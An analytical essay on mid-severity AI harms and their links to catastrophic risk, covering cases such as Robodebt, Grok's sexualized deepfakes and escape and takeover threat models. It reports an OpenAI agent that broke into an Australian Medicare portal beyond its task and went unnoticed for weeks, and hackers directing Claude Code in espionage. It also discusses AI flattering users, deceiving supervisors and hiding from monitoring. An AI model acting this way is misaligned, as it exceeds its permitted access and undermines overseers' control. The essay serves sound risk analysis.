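Robodebt continued even though people had noticed the error. In 2014, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and in January 2017 the agency paused it. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme resumed and ran until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised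 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation before it reached that conclusion. The commission also found that another official had misled colleagues while preparing the proposal for the cabinet. It called both officials' conduct corrupt and serious but did not refer either for prosecution, partly because courts can't use key admissions the officials made to its investigators. It found that the other four people it investigated had not acted corruptly. A watchdog that relies on an agency's own account can therefore miss even a large and widely reported harm.

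Victims have waited a long time for compensation. After new evidence emerged at the royal commission, the government agreed to pay A$475 million on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the deal in June 2026 called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration". The law firm running the scheme expects to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

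Reuters reports that repayments and compensation cost the government A$2.4 billion in total. That figure appears to include debts the government canceled before anyone had paid them, since the two compensation payments and the A$752 million add up to only about A$1.3 billion. The compensation plus the full A$1.763 billion of debts comes to about A$2.35 billion.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair also began before language models. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It could demand back a full year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or another small error. People made these harsh repayment rules, but from 2013 a self-learning model affected who was subjected to them by choosing which applications to check. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. The government resigned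 over the affair in January 2021 and promised each recognized victim at least €30,000. For 40,000 parents that comes to €1.2 billion, which is also level 4.

### Newer decisions about benefits, insurance and arrests

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, repeated part of Robodebt's mistake, using data matching rather than modern AI. It stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because border records suggested they had left the country. The records were incomplete, and many of the families had only been on holiday. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records that would have shown many of these parents were still working in Britain.

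If half of the decisions were wrong and each affected family lost one child's payment of £26 a week for eight weeks, the families would have been temporarily short of about £2.4 million, which is level 3. The problem became public within a few months, and HMRC apologized and restored the payroll check. The error was probably easier to spot than Robodebt's because families noticed that an expected payment hadn't arrived, while Robodebt's victims had to work out what was wrong with a calculation about their income from years earlier.

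Errors in American health insurance can be hard to detect when few people challenge them. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that the company relied on those estimates to cut off care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue.

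The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, if an insurer issued 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win about 180. If the other 99,800 denials were wrong just as often, nearly 90,000 more patients would have lost care they should have had. If patients appealed only the most obvious mistakes and 10% of the remaining denials were wrong, the number would be about 10,000. Both estimates fit the figures in the lawsuit, so neither the size of the harm nor its severity level is known.

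In January 2026, the US government began a six-year trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, but the companies earn a share of the money the program saves, which gives them a reason to refuse too many requests. Independently reviewing a random sample of refusals would be a much better check than waiting for appeals.

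Police errors with facial recognition involve fewer known victims, but the harm to each can be severe. In 2025 a Tennessee grandmother spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a facial recognition match in a bank fraud case. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee. By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after such matches. The count may be incomplete because police departments don't have to publish how often they use the software or how often a match leads them to the wrong person.

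### Fraud with AI's help

In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the company's finance chief and all the other colleagues were deepfakes. This one fraud was level 3. The company could say exactly what had happened, but in most frauds AI's role is much harder to establish.

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 gives total losses of almost $21 billion from about a million complaints. For the first time, it also separated out complaints connected to AI, which numbered about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million. Most of these individual losses were probably level 1 or 2, but their total is level 4.

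The $893 million figure depends heavily on what victims noticed. Someone who recognizes a cloned voice may mention AI in a complaint, but someone who receives a well-written email can't know that a chatbot wrote it. If AI helped with 20% of all reported losses, the true figure would be about $4.2 billion. Many victims also never report fraud. But some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling shares in a fake AI company.

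Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would overstate the harm AI caused, because many of the criminals would have stolen money without it. To estimate AI's effect, investigators would have to know whether it let criminals reach more people, fool a higher proportion of them or take more from each. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. This could mean that AI makes fraud more profitable, or that people who lose a lot describe the fraud in more detail and so are more likely to mention AI.

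Some of the best remedies for fraud don't depend on whether the criminal used AI. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund people tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, so both have a reason to block suspicious payments. The United States has no equivalent rule. The harm may well be neglected there, but the neglect concerns fraud in general more than AI.

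### The Grok deepfakes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Most of the targets were women. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the victim's own post. The practice spread because the feature was free and took a few seconds to use, and because the public posts showed onlookers how to do the same.

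The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's images and estimated that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualized ones in 11 days. About 23,000 appeared to show children. Its estimate implies an average of

3,000,000 / (11 × 24) ≈ 11,400 images an hour,

which is well above the *peak* of 6,700 an hour that Gomez and colleagues cite from another count. The two counts used different definitions and methods. The campaign group also didn't examine the users' requests, so it couldn't say how many of the images showed real people who hadn't consented. Either way, the number of victims was probably in the thousands at least.

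Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Parliament had already passed a ban on creating such images, and Britain now brought it into force. X first limited image editing to paying users and later said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The EU's ban on AI systems made for this purpose followed in July.

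Governments acted even though loss of dignity fits poorly on the severity scale, as Gomez and colleagues point out. The images were easy to find, anyone could see what was wrong with them, and one company controlled both the chatbot and the network that spread its output.

Websites that do the same thing in private had received much less attention than Grok. In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 of these sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The visit count doesn't show how many images the sites produced, so they may not have caused more harm than Grok. But they had operated for longer, often from countries where American courts have little power, and victims might not find out unless someone showed them the pictures. The publicity about Grok helped governments pass rules that also apply to these sites, so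 in this case a burst of attention to a dramatic event may reduce a quieter harm.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

The last case caused the least direct harm. On June 19, 2026, OpenAI was running an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Its task was to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and texts released to parliament.

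OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the welfare agency, which also runs Medicare, 29 days later, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, 92 days after the breach itself. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government also had no fast route for the warning.

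OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. If the agent did none of these things, the breach is level 1 for privacy. Repairs and investigations could have cost more than $1 million, which would make the breach level 3 for money, but the cost is not public.

The response was much larger than the direct harm. The government ordered a rapid review within two weeks of first confirming the flaw. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), officials had to examine reporting duties and thresholds, AI companies' obligations and whether existing penalties were sufficient. Departments also had to check the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). OpenAI apologized and announced an Australian task force (The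 Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to penalize companies that don't report cyber incidents quickly. It is also considering making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent one's AI model from causing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but said similar incidents elsewhere could be more serious (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

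Little of this is law yet. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that legislation would begin in 2027 and might require companies to report breaches. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations ask officials only to consider deadlines for such reports, and that they create no duty and set no start date.

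The incident would probably not have made national news if a human researcher had found the same flaw and emailed the same inbox. There was more reason to worry about the agent, even if the extra coverage looks like a preference for a vivid story about a rogue machine. A researcher usually has permission or at least knows what they are doing, whereas nobody had told this agent to break in, and its developer didn't find out for weeks. Because a company can run the same agent thousands of times, the expected harm from leaving the problem alone could be much greater than that from the first breach.

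People can also direct an agent to break into computer systems. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that Gomez and colleagues rated as serious enough for international escalation. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Responsibility is easier to assign here because the hackers intended the harm, but the victims may never reveal what they lost.

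### What incident databases count

AI incident databases depend on which harms someone has noticed and published, which limits what they can show about how common each level of harm is. Abercrombie and colleagues used one of the largest, the AIAAIC Repository, which draws its more than 1,500 incidents and issues from an estimated 10,000 or more news stories, research papers, legal documents and other reports. They add that harms often go unreported because people know little about the damage AI can do.

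Here is an invented example of what this does to the spread of severities. Suppose that more serious harms are much more likely to become public:

| Level | Real incidents | Chance of an entry | Entries in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Minor | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3 Substantial | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| 4 Severe | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Level 3 makes up 63% of the entries but only about 5% of the real incidents. Someone using the database would greatly overestimate the severity of a typical incident, yet the database also omits 400 of the 500 level 3 incidents. Correcting the counts would require dividing each by the chance that such an incident gets an entry, which nobody knows. That chance also varies within a level. A fatal robotaxi crash almost always makes the news, but the death of a patient whose insurer ended their care may not.

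Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how much is missing. If one lists 100 incidents, another lists 80 and they share 40, and if each finds incidents independently, the total is about

(100 × 80) / 40 = 200.

The two databases together list only 140, so about 60 would be missing from both. In practice, databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so they overlap too much and the estimate would be too low, especially for harms that journalists rarely cover.

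Counting entries also hides how many people each incident harmed. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Robodebt, which had 433,000 victims, and separate entries for individual wrongful arrests. Trends over time are hard to interpret too. Stanford University's AI Index reports that the same database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AI may have caused more harm, but journalists were also writing more about it. For now, these databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many middle-severity harms there are.

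### Why some cases got a response

The cases with the largest totals did not get the fastest responses. The levels below are rough, and the levels for one person or event do not count distress.

| Case | One person or event | Total | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mostly level 1 | Level 4 | Royal commission seven years after the pilot began; compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Often level 2 | Level 4 | Government resigned; compensation |
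| British child benefit | Level 1 | About level 3 | Apology and restored checks within months |
| American insurance denials | Varies | Unknown | Lawsuits |
| AI-related fraud, United States | Mostly level 1 or 2 | Level 4 | Warnings and prosecutions; no general refund rule |
| Grok deepfakes | Level 2 or 3 | At least level 3 | Investigations within weeks; new bans |
| Medicare portal breach | Level 1, without repair costs | The same | Review within weeks; regulator planned |

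The quick responses to Grok and the Medicare breach fit the idea that governments favor vivid events. Robodebt and the Dutch affair fit it less well, because neither began with a single dramatic event, yet both led to some of the most serious political consequences of any automated system. These cases were also chosen partly because they are well known and there is enough information to discuss them. Including failures that nobody has investigated could change the comparison considerably.

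Clear responsibility seems to matter a great deal. One government was responsible for each benefits scheme, one company for Grok and one developer for the Medicare agent, so victims, journalists and opposition politicians knew whom to blame. Fraud involves criminals, banks, phone companies and AI developers, and each can blame the others. Insurance companies are easy to identify, but they can say that a doctor made the final decision.

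Even when responsibility is clear, however, evidence is also necessary. The Australian government was plainly responsible for Robodebt, and critics were already attacking its calculations in 2016, but the scheme continued for three more years. Then Amato's case made the government defend the method in court. The royal commission could later compel officials to produce documents and testify. Grok's images needed no such process because they were already public. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, and a less careful company might never have looked for it. Special reporting duties would have helped less with Robodebt, since the responsible agency also knew the most about it.

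The question about money is the hardest of the four to answer because governments rarely publish what they spend on preventing each type of failure. But several remedies were inexpensive compared with the harm. HMRC only had to restore a check it had removed, and Australia could have followed its own lawyers' advice in 2014. Judged by how much harm more effort would have prevented, Robodebt was badly neglected for years, even while newspapers covered it heavily.

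Insurance denials may be the strongest example of neglect among the current cases, because measuring the problem would take fairly little effort. Independent doctors could review 1,000 randomly chosen denials from an insurer's files and estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points, without waiting for patients to appeal.

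## How smaller harms could build into a catastrophe

If harms such as insurance denials, fraud and flattering chatbots help cause catastrophes, or are early signs of them, some of the same work can prevent both, and the two compete less for money and attention than they seem to. These harms could weaken society until a shock makes it collapse, they could make one another worse, or people could slowly lose influence over the institutions they depend on. The case for each route rests mainly on scenarios and historical analogies, because nobody has seen AI cause a collapse.

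### Wearing society down

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up.

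Kasirzadeh's model comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disruption begins with something small, such as a software error. It spreads along connections, just as one failed power station can bring down a grid. It grows when other systems build on the faulty output, or when its effects make the original problem worse. Past some threshold, a small further push changes the whole system. She applies the model to the economy, politics and the military. For example, governments that expand surveillance may provoke resistance, which they answer with more surveillance.

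| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems with local effects |
| Spread | Quickly reaches almost everything | Moves through particular clusters of institutions |
| Development | Accelerates with nothing to counter it | Builds up as society loses its ability to correct itself |
| Proposed remedy | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Many watchdogs that share data, as in financial regulation |

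Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which goes roughly like this:

1. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into AI-run networks that attack power and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
3. Mass surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves.
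4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. The blackouts crash financial markets and lead to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
7. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

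Many of the early steps are larger versions of middle-severity harms that AI already causes. But simultaneous blackouts on three continents might well be catastrophic even in a healthy society, so the story doesn't clearly show that the catastrophe depended on the earlier harms.

They would make a difference if they slowed society's recovery. In a simple model with invented numbers, society starts with a strength of 100 and collapses if it falls below 40. AI harms cost it 5 points a year, and each year it repairs 20% of the damage so far. The damage stops growing when repairs match new harm, at

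5 / 0.20 = 25 points,

which leaves a strength of 75. A shock that costs 30 points brings society down to 45, and it survives. Now suppose the harms also slow repairs to 10% a year, perhaps because voters no longer agree on what is wrong. The damage then levels off at

5 / 0.10 = 50 points.

The same shock takes society from 50 to 20, and society collapses even though the yearly harm never increased. Recovery therefore fails only if AI damages the means of repair, such as trusted news and capable governments, faster than people can rebuild them. The collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is also permanent.

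Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic also supports the opposing view, since most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines quickly.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States. His complaint that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes risks worse is slightly unfair, because her diagram shows partial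 recoveries. But she doesn't explain why society's ability to correct itself would decline faster than people could organize to defend it.

Resistance has a mixed record. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who study how humanity might survive AI, know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. Unrest has usually delayed automation instead, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Jedlička himself accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power. The lack of bans is only weak evidence that societies would fail to recover, because they can also adapt in other ways, such as paying and retraining people who lose their jobs.

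### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more specific about how harms could weaken society's defenses. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales's model makes three claims:

- AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment, concentrated wealth and wider access to biological weapons.
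- These harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Some of these harms could start out at middle severity. Bales mentions the 2017 WannaCry attack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a level 4 loss on the five-level scale. The model also assumes a fairly ordinary future at the outset, in which no single country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues its goal without limit.

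The harms interact mainly by weakening society's general ability to respond to problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that leaves governments less effective. Frequent attacks could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 used up spare hospital capacity. Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to act. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

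An invented example shows how this could raise the risk of a biological attack:

| Situation | Yearly chance of an attempt | Share of attempts stopped | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Unrest doubles attempts | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Disinformation hampers the authorities | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Both | 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Unrest, but governments improve their defenses | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |

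Alone, unrest adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk and disinformation adds 0.6, for a sum of 0.8. Together they add 1.4.

But harms can also offset one another, as in the last row, where more attempts lead to better defenses and the risk returns to its starting level. Similarly, on a small scale, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal did little direct harm but led to plans for a regulator. Bales concedes in footnotes that dramatic accidents could encourage careful regulation, which would reduce other harms, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of an AI takeover. But Bales doubts that this wariness would make up for society's weaker defenses.

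Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, much as NASA studies how a space mission could fail. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show that harmful interactions are more likely than helpful ones. Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate.

Society would fail to recover only if the harms weakened its defenses more than they prompted improvements, and if the damage lasted. Bales describes three ways it could last. First, a few people, companies or governments could gain so much power that nobody could take it back. Second, AI systems could come to make most important decisions while pursuing easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human well-being, and anyone who stopped using them would lose out to rivals. Third, power-seeking AI could take over a divided and weakened society more easily than a healthy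 one.

### Losing influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that requires neither a collapse nor a deliberate takeover. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. If AI can do what people now do, institutions will no longer need people and may gradually stop serving human interests.

People have influence in the economy because they work and spend what they earn. A company that keeps human workers when AI is cheaper and better will lose business to competitors. As wages fall, ordinary people have less bargaining power and less say, as customers, in what companies produce.

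Culture could change for a similar reason. Ideas that left their followers poor, sick or unable to work have tended to die out because the groups that held them did badly. If AI does the work and also produces much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could spread without that disadvantage.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government gets its money from AI companies and uses AI to run its offices and police its streets, it has less reason to listen to voters and less to fear from a strike or revolt.

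People who lose influence in one area normally try to regain it through another. For example, workers replaced by AI could vote to tax it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this might not work, because economic power affects both politics and culture, and cultural change affects what voters want.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler version of the process, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from their jobs and they can no longer afford basic needs. Public support could help them meet those needs even if the jobs never came back. Recovery would fail only if governments couldn't pay for that support or no longer had a reason to. Everyone would lose influence only if the richest and most powerful people also lost control and couldn't cooperate to get it back.

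*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes that this would happen. If AI systems don't earn wages, the income they generate goes to the people who own them. Humanity as a whole would stay rich, but most people might not. Suppose that wages make up 60% of a country's income and returns on capital make up 40%. If the less wealthy 90% of people earn 70% of the wages and own 15% of the capital, their share of income is

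0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 48%.

If AI did all the work and all income went to owners of capital, their share would fall to 15%, unless governments redistributed some of the money.

The notes conclude that concentration of power is the more likely danger. They estimate that, if AI reliably does what people want, a future in which nobody keeps any power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a guess, but the argument about ownership is strong. The argument is less reassuring for most people, because they would lose their influence either way. Bales also counts permanent, extreme concentration of power as a possible existential catastrophe.

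In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors wrote that even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them, this might not solve collective action problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Arms races show that even well-informed governments can have such problems. But it is harder to believe that the heads of a few governments and companies would all let themselves lose power permanently, especially if they had reliable AI advisers to warn them and help them negotiate.

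### Whether a slow process leaves time to correct it

All these routes take time, so they would seem easier to stop than a sudden takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a reason to postpone work on the problem, since people will understand it better once it begins and may have powerful AI to help them.

The philosopher Vredenburgh explains why people might still not act in time. The precautionary principle tells decision-makers to avoid choices that carry a large enough chance of very serious harm. But if the danger comes from thousands of separate uses of AI, no single use may carry enough risk for the principle to apply. If 1,000 decisions each add an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is

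1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

Someone who considered each decision separately could reasonably approve all of them. Trajectory neglect is a similar problem, in which each of a chatbot's replies looks harmless on its own.

Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but think an ideal decision-maker could avoid it. Each year of using AI makes it harder to give up later, so a careful decision-maker would include that future risk in today's choice. At some point the total risk would exceed whatever limit the principle sets. In practice, someone would have to keep track of the total, and governments would have to agree to act on it. The harm from leaded gasoline built up slowly enough to give regulators time to remove the lead, but they did so only after half a century of harm.

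As Kasirzadeh says, not all of AI's social risks have existential implications. Bales tentatively suggests concentrating on the harms that put too much power in a few hands or weaken society's ability to respond to problems. An extra $70 a month in rent does little of either, although it may be well worth preventing for its own sake. A government that uses software to avoid answering complaints is more worrying, even if less money is involved.

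### The accident pyramid

Small failures could also be useful warnings, even if they don't cause larger ones. This idea has a long history in industrial safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, updated these ratios using about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For every serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

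Safety managers drew these figures as a pyramid, with near misses at the bottom and serious injuries or deaths at the top. Many concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. If the same were true of AI, a company could lower the risk of catastrophe by fixing everyday errors.

The ratios are unreliable, however. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check them. His ratio also described repeated accidents of the same kind to the same person, while managers often apply it to all the accidents in a workplace. Different hazards have very different ratios. Suppose a building company has 1,000 slips a year, of which one in 10,000 is fatal, and 50 falls from scaffolding, of which one in 50 is fatal. It should expect

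1,000 / 10,000 + 50 / 50 = 1.1 deaths a year.

Halving the number of slips would cut total accidents by 48% but expected deaths by only about 5%. A 1998 study of Finnish construction found that deaths tended to be rarer when other accidents were more common, which may partly reflect better reporting at safer workplaces. Before the Texas City explosion, BP's managers mistakenly took falling injury rates as evidence that the refinery was safe.

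### When a near miss is informative

A small failure is a useful warning of a larger one when both have the same cause. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the problem in about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators made the same mistake and about half the reactor core melted. Engineers had understood the earlier failure, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

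American nuclear regulators now estimate how close such events came to damaging a reactor core. They count an event as a precursor if there was at least a one-in-a-million chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. This is much more informative than counting every fault at a plant, because regulators can't learn anything about the cooling system from a broken light in the parking lot.

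A similar estimate for AI might start with how often agents break into outside systems. If they did so 50 times a year, 2% of those systems controlled something critical, and developers failed to stop the agent in time in 5% of those cases, the expected number of serious incidents would be

50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year,

or one every 20 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation would also be too optimistic if the safeguards tended to fail together, for instance because an agent capable of breaking into a power company could also hide from its developer's monitoring.

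Whether an AI incident is a useful precursor depends on which disaster people want to predict:

| Incident | Possible larger disaster | Is there a shared cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal | An agent damages critical infrastructure | Yes: it went beyond its task, and its developer noticed late |
| Hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Attackers shut down power grids | Largely: the skills overlap, but spies usually avoid causing damage |
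| Chatbots flattered users and supported their delusions | A more capable AI deceives the people supervising it | Possibly: training can reward an AI for winning approval in both cases |
| Robodebt continued despite years of complaints | People lose influence over the state | Partly: officials could ignore the people affected, but the system didn't need AI |
| Police arrested people after wrong facial recognition matches | An AI escapes human control | No: the software made an error and officers trusted it |
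| Chatbots gave wrong voting information | An AI escapes human control | No: the answers were out of date or simply wrong |

The Medicare breach is the best example because the same failure could happen again with a more capable agent and a more important target. Preventing such failures would reduce both dangers. Correcting wrong voting dates has its own benefits but would do almost nothing to stop an AI from escaping control, so a count that gave both incidents equal weight would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The wrongful arrests could still be relevant to a different disaster, such as a state using faulty surveillance to suppress its opponents.

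Near misses may also be absent just when society is becoming more fragile. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks before a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, they kept less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others. These small shortfalls therefore didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until reserves were too low to absorb a shock.

Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used stress tests to find out whether banks could survive a severe recession or market crash. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. A hospital could start by switching off its AI tools for a day, with extra staff on hand, and checking which tasks its doctors and nurses could no longer do safely.

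## How to weigh rare catastrophes against frequent harms

A foundation might have to choose between testing how hospitals cope without their AI tools and studying how an AI system could escape human control. Analysts can compare such different dangers by their expected harm:

expected harm = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

where each L is a possible loss and each p is its probability.

Money should go where the next dollar prevents the most harm, which isn't always the danger with the greatest expected harm. In an invented example, risk A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1 million people, and harm B kills 2,000 people every year. Another $10 million would cut A by 1%, preventing an expected 10 deaths a year, or B by 5%, preventing 100.

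| Danger | Expected deaths a year | Reduction from $10 million | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it would kill 1 million | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| B | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| A, if it would kill 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

If A is a rare catastrophe and B is a frequent harm that is five times as easy to reduce, the better use of money depends on how many people A would kill. If A would kill 1 million, B causes twice as many expected deaths, so the same money saves ten times as many lives when spent on B. If A would kill 1 billion, the money saves a hundred times as many lives when spent on A. At a death toll of 10 million, it saves the same number of lives either way.

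Misjudging how easily people can reduce A matters just as much. If the $10 million cut A by 0.001% instead of 1%, it would save only 10 expected lives even with a billion at stake, and B would again be the better choice.

The size of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out, catastrophic losses tend to have "fat tails", meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. Suppose that A, if it happens, has a 90% chance of killing 100,000 people, a 9% chance of killing 1 million and a 1% chance of killing 1 billion. The average toll is

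0.90 × 100,000 + 0.09 × 1 million + 0.01 × 1 billion ≈ 10.2 million.

About 98% of that average comes from the least likely case. Someone who planned for the typical version of A would plan for about a hundredth of the expected deaths.

The option not chosen may still be worth the money. Viscusi and Zeckhauser value each death prevented at about $9 million, so even the 10 lives saved from A are worth $90 million, nine times the cost. They recommend reducing each risk until the cost of reducing it further equals the benefit. By that standard, both A and B should be funded, and choosing between them is necessary only if the budget can't cover both.

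### What 272 experts expect

Nobody has reliable figures like these for AI. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to get expert estimates. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts estimated the chance of each level of harm by 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

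Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is level 5 on the five-level scale. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of level 5, business as usual | Chance of level 5, with mitigations | Chance of level 3 or 4, business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 42–79% |
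| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 43–79% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 50–83% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 46–82% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 53–87% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether or not anyone misuses them. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries race to release AI before it is safe.

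The ranges in the last column follow from the average severity and the chance of level 5. The chance of middle-severity harm is smallest if all the remaining probability falls on levels 2 and 4. For dangerous capabilities, that gives

(3.49 − 2 − 3 × 0.215) / 2 ≈ 42%.

Experts thought middle-severity harm was at least about twice as likely as catastrophe, even for the risks they rated most severe. The same risk can cause either, so the choice between "catastrophic risks" and "middle-severity risks" is partly a false one.

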